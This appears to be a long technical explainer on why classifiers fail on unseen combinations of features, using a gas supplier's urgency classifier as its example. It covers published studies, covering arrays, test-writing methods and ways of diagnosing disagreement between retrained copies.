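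The clearest comparison comes from Uselis and colleagues, who trained two networks on 60,000 coloured digits each. The network trained with each digit in 4 of 10 colours got 66.0% of the unseen combinations right. With each digit in 8 of 10 colours, accuracy rose to 95.1%, although each combination had half as many pictures.

Extra combinations help partly because they make the shortcut less useful. If each colour appears on k digits equally often, a classifier that guesses the digit from the colour alone is right 1/k of the time on the training data. That is 100% for k = 1, 25% for k = 4 and 12.5% for k = 8, compared with 10% by chance. Another 50,000 pictures of the same combinations would not change these percentages, so colour would be just as useful for fitting the training data as before.

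Coverage is a useful warning sign, but it does not predict accuracy by itself. Accuracy on unseen combinations also rose when Uselis and colleagues increased n and kept k the same, even though the training set then covers a smaller share of the grid. Perhaps a network that has to tell 14 shapes apart needs better features than one that has to tell 3 apart.

### What changes inside the network

To find out what the extra combinations do, Uselis and colleagues examined the features that the networks had learned. They first tested whether a linear classifier could read each value from the features if it had training examples of every combination. Then they measured how well a sum of two vectors, one for each feature value, reproduces the network's internal representation of a picture. They report this as R², which is 1 for a perfect match. Three phases emerged as coverage rose:

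| Share of combinations in the training set | Accuracy when a linear classifier trains on all combinations | Do the features add? | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | below 80% | no | about chance |
| About 25% to 75% | about 100% | partly | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | about 100% | mostly (R² above 0.8) | above 90% on most datasets |

The middle phase matters most for repair. By then the network's features contain the information about shape and colour, but a classifier trained only on the seen combinations misclassifies the others. Labels for the missing combinations could correct the final layer without changing the features. In the first phase the features are poor, so the network has to learn better ones.

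If features add perfectly, two combinations per value are enough. In the grid above, the features of a blue 0 would equal those of a green 0, plus those of a blue 3, minus those of a green 3, and the training set contains all three. The proof extends this to the whole grid, because a chain of seen combinations links every value to every other when k = 2, but not when k = 1.

The network that scored about 22% also had two combinations per value. It failed because six combinations were too few for it to learn the additive features that the proof requires. The result is therefore more relevant to training a small classifier on a good pretrained encoder than to training a network from scratch.

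The percentages do not carry over directly to small hand-labelled sets. These networks started from random weights and trained on thousands of images, whereas most small text classifiers use word counts or a pretrained encoder. To give the networks the best possible chance, Uselis and colleagues also chose the saved version of each one that was most accurate on the test set. A builder who has no labelled examples of the unseen combinations cannot do this, and would probably get somewhat worse results from the same networks. The comparison between combinations and examples is more likely to carry over than the size of any drop.

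### Pretrained features

Even a large pretraining dataset can lack many feature combinations. Uselis and colleagues checked LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most noun-adjective pairs never occur together in it. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple", for example, are rare or absent.

They also tested pretrained networks directly. CLIP learned from images and their captions, and DINO from images without labels. Uselis and colleagues froze these networks and trained a small classifier on their features, which is the image counterpart of an activation probe. On a dataset of invented shapes, accuracy on unseen combinations depended heavily on how many combinations the small classifier had trained on:

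| Frozen network | Linear probe, 25% of combinations seen | Linear probe, 93% seen | Probe with hidden layers, 25% seen | Probe with hidden layers, 93% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 59% | 79% | 55% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60% | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 68% | 86% | 70% | 95% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 61% | 76% | 64% | 84% |

All the pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but coverage still mattered for all of them. The hidden layers helped most at high coverage, which suggests that a linear probe cannot use some of the information in the features.

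Uselis and colleagues used only two combinations per value to compute a vector for each value, as in the proof, and then used these vectors to classify unseen combinations. The best network exceeded 90% on at least one feature in every dataset, but no network was perfect. CLIP was better with colours, and the newer DINOv2 was better with shapes. A pretrained encoder can therefore be additive for one feature but not another, and a builder has no obvious way to know which without testing.

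Camposampiero and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, generally did worse on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch. The pretraining data cannot fully explain the disagreement, because a frozen ImageNet network did better than training from scratch in the other study. Fine-tuning may be the cause, since it can overwrite useful features while fitting the seen combinations. But this is a guess, because the two studies also differ in their datasets and scoring methods.

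Freezing the encoder is not always better, however. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical. A CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on pairs of squiggles scored 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photos of objects. With the same encoder frozen instead, a linear probe on its features scored 81.9% on new squiggles but only 51% to 56% on the other three kinds, where guessing gives 50%.

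Like "not good", the task is an exclusive or, so a linear probe can solve it only if the frozen features already encode sameness, whereas fine-tuning can create a feature for it. The training examples also mattered. The same kind of network fine-tuned on photos scored 100% on new photos and 50.0% on squiggles, probably because photos, unlike squiggles, can be compared by colour and texture. These tests are harder than the polite gas leak in one respect, because they involve unseen feature values as well as unseen combinations.

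Probes on newer encoders are also worse at recognising familiar properties in unfamiliar objects. In *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025), Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise properties such as "has four legs" in pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. When they divided the objects at random, probes on the SigLIP encoder had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) 45 points above a random baseline. When they kept whole categories, such as containers, out of the training set, the margin fell to 32.1 points. For DINOv3, it fell from 40.0 to 27.1. Some of the fall may come from the division itself, because keeping categories together makes it difficult to balance the number of positive examples.

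### Architecture

The comparison by Camposampiero and colleagues covers more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets. The training sets left out about 60% of the feature combinations. An answer counted as correct only if the network got every labelled feature of the picture right.

Accuracy depended heavily on how close a test picture was to the training set. Some test pictures shared all but one of their feature values with a training picture, while others shared only one value with any of them. On two of the datasets, most networks were almost perfect on unseen combinations when pairs or larger groups of the values had appeared together in training, but struggled when the values had only appeared separately. This fits the earlier point that covering small groups of values can matter as much as covering full combinations. No network could handle feature values that were absent from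 training.

Among ordinary networks, plain fully connected ones did worst and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, did best. Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers were consistently better in the study by Uselis and colleagues. On coloured digits with 4 of 10 colours per digit, a transformer scored 71.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 66.0%, but on the invented shapes the transformer scored 66.0% and the ResNet-50 scored 80.1%. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference in the study by Camposampiero and colleagues.

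Giving each feature its own network improved accuracy much more, because errors in predicting colour then never change the weights that learn shape. Averaged over the datasets, this beat ConvNeXt by about 21 points. On a dataset of abstract puzzle figures, accuracy rose from 11.3% for a single small ResNet to 76.1% for separate ones. The separate networks needed 300% to 600% more parameters, but separating only the first layer reached 66.2% with at most 16% more.

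The gas supplier could copy this design by training one classifier for danger and another for tone. It would need labels for both features, and a danger classifier trained on the 50 original messages could still learn tone. Separate networks help when the training set contains some evidence that the features are different.

### Small classifiers and prompted language models

A language model that works from a written instruction has a clear advantage on unseen combinations because it isn't trained on the gas supplier's mailbox, so it can't learn from it that urgent messages are angry. It may still misclassify the polite message about a gas leak for other reasons, such as associations from its pretraining or a company rule that the instruction leaves out.

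Recent comparisons do not measure how large this advantage is. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on accuracy, speed and price, but it uses standard datasets rather than shifted inputs. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) shifts only the format of the prompt. Fine-tuning removed the differences in accuracy between formats, but the film reviews being classified stayed the same. A useful comparison would test both kinds of classifier on the same messages from the empty entries of the training table.

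The evidence is less encouraging for fine-tuned encoders alone. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa, a widely used text encoder, matches or beats specialised detectors of machine-written text when the training and test data come from the same collection. RoBERTa did worse on collections absent from training. Training on several collections gave better results than detectors without fine-tuning, but accuracy on the remaining collection was still far below the same-source level. Adding more sources may not provide the kind of variety needed for a new one.

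### How far retrained copies differ

Two copies of a network trained with the same data and settings can behave very differently on unseen combinations. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the encoder BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained encoder and differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

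On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentences on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested sentence pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not imply the second, but a classifier that uses only shared words will label it as implied. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%.

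The copies seem to have learned different rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that handle word order and the copies that rely on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Gradually changing the weights of a copy in one group to match those of a copy in the other makes the fit to the training data worse partway through. Further training on the same examples is therefore unlikely to move a copy from the wrong group to the right one.

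Differences on ordinary test data are usually much smaller, and some of them are only sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. Choosing the best 15% of runs on validation data improved test accuracy by 0.09 points. For the larger version of BERT, the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was 2.08 points, ten times as large, so stability differs even between closely related encoders.

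Small training sets can widen the spread between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) reports results for medical scan classifiers with 274 to 537 training cases. In three such tasks, the probability that a scan with the disease scored higher than one without it varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.024. In the paper's simulations, a spread of only 1 point made many comparisons unreliable. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point difference between two classifiers left more than a 5% chance that the higher-scoring one was worse.

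Some small training runs fail outright. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 700 examples to imitate a larger model. In one setting, a run collapsed to a score of 0.9%, and the standard deviation over three runs was 48.7 points. The study had only three to six runs per setting, too few to show how often such collapses happen.

The same-different networks also split into two groups. Tartaglini and colleagues trained each network five times, changing only the order of the training examples. Four runs of the best network, the transformer fine-tuned on squiggles, were nearly perfect on the other kinds of object, while one did substantially worse. For the best convolutional network, two of the five runs did worse than the other three. A builder who trained once and tested on squiggles would not have seen this split.

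Simple linear models such as ridge regression are different because they have a single best set of weights, so changing the random seed doesn't change the classifier. With s = 3, every copy of the gas supplier's classifier gives the polite gas leak message the same score, −0.80. Copies can therefore agree because the method always produces the same arbitrary result.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. The transformers differed only in the pretraining seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each one to compute the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the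 two groups.

All 278 networks had pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on examples of the familiar kind was 0.89, and networks that failed on mixed examples did as well on these as networks that succeeded. Pretraining loss predicted accuracy on mixed examples only weakly, as just two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 best on those examples.

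The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, and only borderline networks varied much from run to run. BERT may have been borderline for sentences with swapped words, which would explain why McCoy and colleagues found such large differences without changing the pretraining.

Yang and Park traced the differences to the networks' internal maps of the cities. When they trained two poor networks to copy a good network's internal representation, accuracy on mixed examples after fine-tuning rose from about 0.07 to 0.28 and 0.27. Copying the good network's outputs instead had no effect. They repeated the main result with Pythia-160M, a small language model. Copying the representation of a better-trained seed raised its accuracy on two-step questions from 0.256 to 0.403. Most of the evidence still comes from the artificial city task.

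Adding missing combinations after pretraining can fail. Yang and Park pretrained some networks on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then trained them on those missing relations. None of 25 such runs generalised to mixed examples in the angle task. The networks had formed two separate maps, and the later training made the maps less distinct without combining them into one.

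Ordinary fine-tuning can hide a poor representation because it changes the network until it fits the training examples. When Yang and Park limited how far the representation could change, networks with poor representations could no longer fit even the familiar examples well. Accuracy on familiar examples then became a better guide to accuracy on mixed ones, and the correlation between the two rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Someone who downloads an encoder cannot repeat its pretraining with another seed, but can compare several encoders this way before choosing one to fine-tune.

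## Finding the combinations on which a classifier fails

The gas supplier can find its unseen combinations before running any tests by tabulating its training data. An audit then tests the combinations missing from the table. Finding failures that depend on features the table doesn't include requires other methods.

### Tabulating the training data

The first step is to list the features that should affect the answer, such as whether a message reports a danger and whether the danger is still present, and those that should not, such as tone, length, spelling or whether the message came by email or web form. The labelling instructions usually contain the first group. Listing the second takes more imagination. McKenzie and colleagues varied tone, length, language and style in their synthetic messages, and those four are a good start.

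Someone then marks which features each training message has and counts the messages with each combination, separately for each label. Fifty messages and ten features take 500 quick decisions. A language model can mark thousands of messages, but a person should check a sample, because Zhou and Li had to correct many of a language model's urgency labels.

Empty entries are the unseen combinations. Entries whose examples all have the same label should also be checked, and both filled entries in the gas supplier's table are of this kind. This is fine if the combination always determines the label, but an angry customer may also describe smoke from a boiler that an engineer has since replaced. That message can wait, but the classifier can't learn to treat it differently from 25 messages about smoke that are all urgent. Checking each feature on its own for the same problem would flag tone as a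 possible shortcut.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adapted methods from software testing for such tables. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* lists measures that compare how often combinations occur in examples of a class and in examples outside it. Counts matter because one training example of a combination may be too few to influence a model, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*. In their pilot study on a single dataset, uneven counts sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and more data did not always remove the effect.

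### Covering every pair

Nobody will write a test message for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features. Testing every pair of features is much cheaper. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings, which makes 180 settings in total. Six messages can cover them all:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a danger | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
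| Angry tone | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Business customer | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sent by web form | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Over 100 words | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mentions a bill | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Has written before | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Spelling mistakes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Uses the word "urgent" | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
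| Mentions an appointment | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Every feature is "no" in message 1, so that message covers "no, no" for every pair. Each feature is "yes" in three of the other five messages, and no two features have the same three. Any two sets of three messages out of five overlap, so both features in a pair are "yes" in at least one message. Because the sets differ, each feature is also "yes" in some message where the other is "no". Message 4 is the polite danger report that the training set lacks.

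Such a table is called a covering array. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) describes a construction for the mathematics software Sage that uses N messages to cover all pairs of up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) features, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. Five messages are enough for 4 features, and six for 10. Covering every group of three takes only a few more. In an example from *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019), 13 tests of ten on/off settings cover all 960 combinations of values for three settings.

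The same idea gives a measure of how complete a dataset is. If D_t is the set of t-way settings that occur in a dataset and U_t is the set of all valid ones, its t-way coverage is

coverage = |D_t| / |U_t|

High coverage can be misleading. If the gas supplier's 50 messages varied freely in the other eight features, they could contain 178 of the 180 pair settings (98.9%), missing only "danger, polite" and "no danger, angry". The list of missing settings is therefore more useful than the percentage.

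Often it is hard to say which settings are valid. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem with a measure that compares two datasets. It gives the share of settings in the data the classifier will face, T, that are absent from its training data, S:

difference = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

If last month's mail contained all four combinations of danger and tone, the difference for this pair would be 2/4, or 0.5. Calculating it this way requires someone to mark the features in last month's mail, but not to decide which combinations are possible.

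Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Their four features were the digit itself, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map produced by another network. They called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of values never occurred in the training data:

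| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the table did find difficult inputs. But accuracy on covered images also fell sharply, because the features captured rotation only indirectly, through the map. When Cody and colleagues left the map out in early experiments, coverage did not correlate with errors. The overall share of missing pairs was also a poor guide to accuracy. It stayed between 5% and 10% from 15° to 90°, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The usefulness of coverage therefore depends on which features are listed. If the gas supplier's table had left out tone, it would have shown no problem.

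### When pairs are not enough

Pairwise testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors (*TestifAI*, 2026). This is well established for conventional software, but the evidence for machine learning is less reassuring. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions about photos and damaged the photos in five ways, such as blur, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for each question on four models, so they could calculate what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

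The researchers looked for questions that a model answered correctly after each change alone but got wrong after at least one combination of changes. For two versions of Qwen, an openly available model, a covering array of 25 conditions found 53% and 57% of these questions on average. Starting with the strongest damage found 65% and 68% with the same number of tests. Starting with the conditions that had caused the most failures in other models found about 80%. Someone who replaces an urgency classifier can do the same by keeping the combinations on which the old one failed and testing them first.

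A covering array is still worth running, because testing six messages takes almost no effort and can reveal a gross error. Even if the classifier gets all six right, the marked combinations still need their own tests.

### Writing the test inputs

For the gas supplier, the marked combinations are polite danger reports and angry messages without a danger. The test messages must fall outside the training mailbox's usual pattern, so someone must search for them or write them. A person should label each one, since the classifier's own training rule would repeat the error.

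An easy way to write test messages is to take a real message and change one thing. Gardner and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 and called the results contrast sets. For each of ten language datasets, people who knew the dataset well, usually its creators, made small changes to test items that typically changed the correct answer. Models scored up to 25 points lower on the changed items than on the original test sets. Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model got a whole set of closely related items right. For the gas supplier, a set might contain a polite report of a gas leak, the same message with a question about a bill in place of the leak, and angry versions of both. A classifier that uses only tone gets two of the four messages right in each such set, so it scores 50% on individual messages but gets no complete set right.

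Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed a broader approach in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), modelled on software testing. Their CheckList method uses three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer, such as "I can smell gas."
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as adding an insult to a question about a bill.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the score in a known direction, such as adding a smell of gas to a message, which should never lower its urgency.

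The second and third kinds of test need no new labels, only a rule for how two outputs should relate. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

Both methods are now six years old, and later work has examined how models that pass such tests can still fail. Many invariance tests make one change at a time. Wan and Wang tested two Qwen models, which passed the original question and all 40 single-change tests on 540 and 658 questions respectively. The models failed 29% and 26% of these questions under at least one combination of changes. For example, slight blur and a few misread characters were each harmless, but together they changed a correct answer of "black" to "brown". Even among questions where the models also passed the 25 strongest combinations, they failed 14% and 11% under some weaker one.

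About 90% of these failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the same inputs again, while fewer than 1% of matched passing inputs turned into failures. Most of the failures were therefore probably not flukes, even though each question had 400 chances to fail. On average, fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed, so an overall failure rate would have hidden that more than a quarter of the questions were vulnerable. Wan and Wang tested large models that answer in words, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often an urgency classifier would fail. The test plan should still change tone and length together as well as separately.

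### How many inputs per combination

In conventional software, a faulty combination usually fails every time, so one test is enough to find it. But a classifier may fail on only a few polite danger reports, depending on the wording. If it gets 20% of them wrong, one test message will miss the problem 80% of the time, five will miss it 33% of the time, and 30 will miss it about 0.1% of the time.

The reverse calculation shows what a clean result proves. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still at least 5% is the usual 95% upper limit:

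p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Inputs tested, no errors | Error rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the classifier makes no errors on 30 polite danger reports, it may still misread up to one in ten such reports. A single error among the 30 raises that limit to about 15%. Other formulas give slightly different limits. In the study by Wan and Wang, two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that every one had kept its meaning. The formula used in the study put the lower limit on the share that kept their meaning at 98.7%, so up to 1.3% of the altered questions might have changed meaning.

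The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent draws from the messages the classifier will receive. Thirty copies of one sentence with different street names are closer to one test than to thirty. It helps to have several people write the messages and to vary the other features, so that the same 30 messages also cover many pairs. Even then, the result applies to polite danger reports written by colleagues, and customers may write differently.

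The limit also applies to only one combination at a time. If a builder tests 20 combinations with 30 inputs each and finds no errors, the simple correction of dividing the 5% by 20 gives a limit of about 18% that holds for all 20 at once. For a few combinations where an error could be dangerous, testing 100 or 300 inputs each may be worth the effort. For the rest, 30 are enough to find the large failures that unseen combinations tend to produce.

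### Failures that nobody listed

All of this depends on someone having thought of tone. Three other approaches look for patterns in a classifier's errors with less guidance.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) run an image classifier on a labelled held-out set and convert each image into a list of numbers with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. For each class, they then train a linear classifier to separate the images that the image classifier got right from those it got wrong. The linear classifier's weights define a direction in CLIP's space, and images further along it are harder for the image classifier. Because CLIP places captions in the same space, the captions furthest in that direction describe the failure in words.

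One test used a classifier trained to tell old faces from young ones, on data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors. In another test, most images of one subtype were removed from each of 20 classes, for example the beavers from "aquatic mammals". The top caption named the missing subtype in 80% of the classes. The method also found patterns that had not been introduced deliberately. A chest X-ray classifier did poorly on healthy patients X-rayed from the front, a position common for people too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 38% of the images of healthy patients but 60% of those flagged.

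The method finds only the most prominent failure in each class, and it needs a labelled set that contains the failure. In the experiment with faces, the held-out set had equal numbers of all four groups. The gas supplier's held-out messages are missing the same feature combinations as its training messages, so the classifier makes no errors on them and the method cannot find a direction.

Generated inputs make it possible to test rare combinations. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to produce pictures of them. They described minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They used a covering array to reduce these to 1,230 that still included every combination of values for any three properties, and generated 16 pictures of each. One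 classifier labelled 25% of the pictures of a small orange minivan, seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest, as snowplows. Another classifier, a vision transformer, made this mistake on 300 of 1,000 pictures, though changing any one of the properties alone did not mislead it. Pairwise testing might have missed this failure, because it took at least three properties to explain most of the variation in the snowplow scores.

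This approach needs no labelled pictures of rare cases, but someone has to name the properties. It cannot find a failure that depends on a property outside the list or on one that is hard to put into words. The generator can also draw the wrong thing, and the test may then count a correct answer as an error. In a trial with cars, an automatic check found the requested colour, background and type in about 89% of the pictures. Error rates on generated pictures may also differ from those on real photos. ConvNeXt classified only 1% of the generated minivans as snowplows, but it made the same mistake on 6 of 16 real photos chosen to match the description. For a text classifier, a language model can write the messages, and a person can quickly check whether a "polite danger report" is polite and reports a danger.

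People and language models can also describe what a classifier's errors have in common. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, collected text that two classifiers misclassified with at least 65% confidence. To obtain more errors, they used programs that swap words or characters without changing the meaning. Crowdworkers or GPT-3.5 then suggested why the classifier had failed, for example because "dejected" had replaced "sad". They also suggested a different cause that might produce further errors, and wrote new examples for both causes.

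Retraining the classifiers with the new examples tested the descriptions. The classifiers made 23% fewer confident errors on average when the language model had written the examples, and 22% fewer when people had. Adding correctly labelled copies of known errors reduced confident errors by only 7% to 9%. The evidence that the descriptions were right is indirect, because nobody knew the true blind spots in the main experiments.

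People and the language model both have weaknesses as helpers. People did best on a paraphrase task, where their examples cut one classifier's confident errors from 952 to 418. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which the language model missed. But on a task that several participants misunderstood, the human examples increased one classifier's errors by 5%. The language model was more consistent and cost $46, compared with $1,072 for the 168 participants. With either helper, the method requires errors that someone has already found. The gas supplier may get more use from a colleague who reads the 50 training messages and asks what they have in common, because this doesn't require any known errors.

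### Testing every input

Sampling is unnecessary when the classifier can receive only a limited number of inputs. The simplest version of the gas supplier's classifier has two yes-or-no inputs. With the weights from the first example (1 for danger, 4 for anger and a constant of −2.5), its four scores are:

| | Angry tone | Polite tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports a danger** | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| **Reports no danger** | 0.82 | 0.08 |

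The classifier's scores for both unseen combinations are on the wrong side of 0.5, and no further tests are needed to confirm this. Checking every possible input is also practical for a web form with ten tick boxes, because a computer can classify all 1,024 possible forms almost instantly. It is impossible for free text, where each combination contains an unlimited number of possible messages.

If only two of the ten boxes should affect the answer, the 1,024 possible forms fall into four groups of 256, and every form in a group should get the same class. A person decides the correct class for each group instead of labeling every form, and the computer lists every form that the classifier assigned to a different class.

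## Split outputs, their causes and what to do with them

A classifier's output is split when its score lies close to the threshold, or when copies retrained with a different random seed or a different sample of the same data predict different classes. A split output can have three causes: people disagree about the right label, the training data does not determine it, or the message contains familiar features that suggest different classes. The score alone does not show which cause applies, and the remedy for one cause does little for the others.

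### Three ways to reach 0.5

A customer of the gas supplier writes in April that the heating has stopped and there is a baby in the house. Some employees would call this urgent, and others would book an engineer for next week. If employees are evenly divided, 0.5 is a fair score, and a better classifier would give the same score.

The polite message about a gas leak is different because every employee would call it urgent. The ridge classifier, which weighs danger and tone equally, scores it exactly on the threshold only because no training message shows which of the two features matters.

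The message about smoke from a boiler that an engineer has since replaced is an example of the third cause. Employees agree that it can wait, and the training set may contain a few messages like it. But if the smoke raises the score as much as the replacement lowers it, the total still ends up in the middle. Usually a few more examples would correct the weights. However, no weights are correct for some labels, such as those of the product reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". If the training set has equal numbers of all four phrases and the classifier has one feature per word, each word occurs as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so a linear classifier ends up with weights of zero and scores every phrase 0.5.

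### Three checks, in order

The first check is to have several people label the input without seeing the classifier's score or one another's answers. This comes first because the other two checks are useful only if the input has a right answer. Two or three people are not enough. If the staff would split evenly on a message, three of them will still all agree 25% of the time, while five will all agree 6% of the time. When many outputs are split, it's better to have five people label 30 of the messages than to have many more people label only a few.

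The second check is to look up the input's combination in the table of training data and count its examples for each label. This takes a minute once the table exists.

The third is to train ten copies and compare their scores for the input. Training ten copies of a linear model or a probe takes very little computing, while ten fine-tuned encoders may take an afternoon. Together the results usually suggest a cause:

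| Do people agree? | Training examples of the combination | Scores of the ten copies | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any number | Often all near 0.5 | Disputed label | Clarify the labelling rule, or train on the votes |
| Yes | None or very few | Far apart, or alike by accident | Missing data | Label examples of the combination |
| Yes | Many, all with the same label | All near 0.5 | Features that the model cannot combine | Add a feature or use a richer model |
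| Yes | Many, with both labels | All near 0.5 | A feature missing from the table | Find the feature and split the combination |

A message can have two of these problems at once. If the employees disagree about a type of message that is also missing from the training set, they need to agree on the rule before anyone labels new examples.

### What ten copies can show

Two sets of ten copies can have the same average score for different reasons. In one set, every copy scores the message 0.5. In the other, five copies score it 0.95 and five score it 0.05. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, separates the two cases. For a score p it is

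H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or p = 1. The disagreement between the copies is the entropy of their average score minus the average of their own entropies:

| Scores of the ten copies | Entropy of the average score | Average entropy of the copies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

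In the second row, each copy is nearly certain, and disagreement between the copies accounts for 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. The training data evidently allows two rules that give opposite answers for this message, so labeled examples with its combination of features should help. The copies in the first row do not disagree, which fits a disputed label or features that cancel out.

Ten copies are a reasonable number if the aim is to notice messages on which training runs differ. Suppose 80% of all the copies one could train would label a message "can wait". Two random copies would give it the same label 68% of the time, and the disagreement would go unnoticed. With five copies this would happen 33% of the time, and with ten copies 11%.

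The share of inputs with split outputs varies widely between tasks. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of 20 medical image classifiers. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer. With one network design, the copies failed to agree on 1.2% of blood cell images, and with another they failed to agree on 50% of breast ultrasound images, a task with only 546 training images. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that are equally good overall give conflicting answers for the same patient.

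Overall accuracy was not a good reason to prefer one copy to another. Accuracy on the ultrasound images differed by up to 16 points between copies, but with so few test images, even that difference could have been due to chance. The copies that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images. If a hospital had picked the copy with the best validation score, some diagnoses would in effect have depended on the random seed.

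A more accurate network can reduce the number of split votes. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one from the same family, average accuracy on the ultrasound images rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and the share with full agreement barely changed. But 5.2% of the X-rays switched between full agreement and disagreement, so a builder who replaces a network should check again which inputs are split.

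### When the copies share a bias

Comparing copies can only reveal a gap in the data if something that differs between them affects the answer. For the gas supplier's ridge classifier, a new seed makes no difference, and neither does a new random sample of 50 drawn from its 50 messages, because they all contribute the same squared error. The copies therefore don't disagree on the polite gas leak, even though missing data put it on the threshold or in the wrong class.

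A method designed for models without a random seed has the same limit. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) propose redrawing the labels. The builder trains the classifier once and treats its score for each training example as the probability of a positive label. The builder then draws new labels with those probabilities and retrains, many times over. The variance in an input's score across these retrained classifiers, which they call regret, estimates how much the score depended on chance. The method suits outcomes such as loan repayment, where the same applicant might or might not have repaid. George and colleagues propose using it to help decide which inputs need review by a person or further labels.

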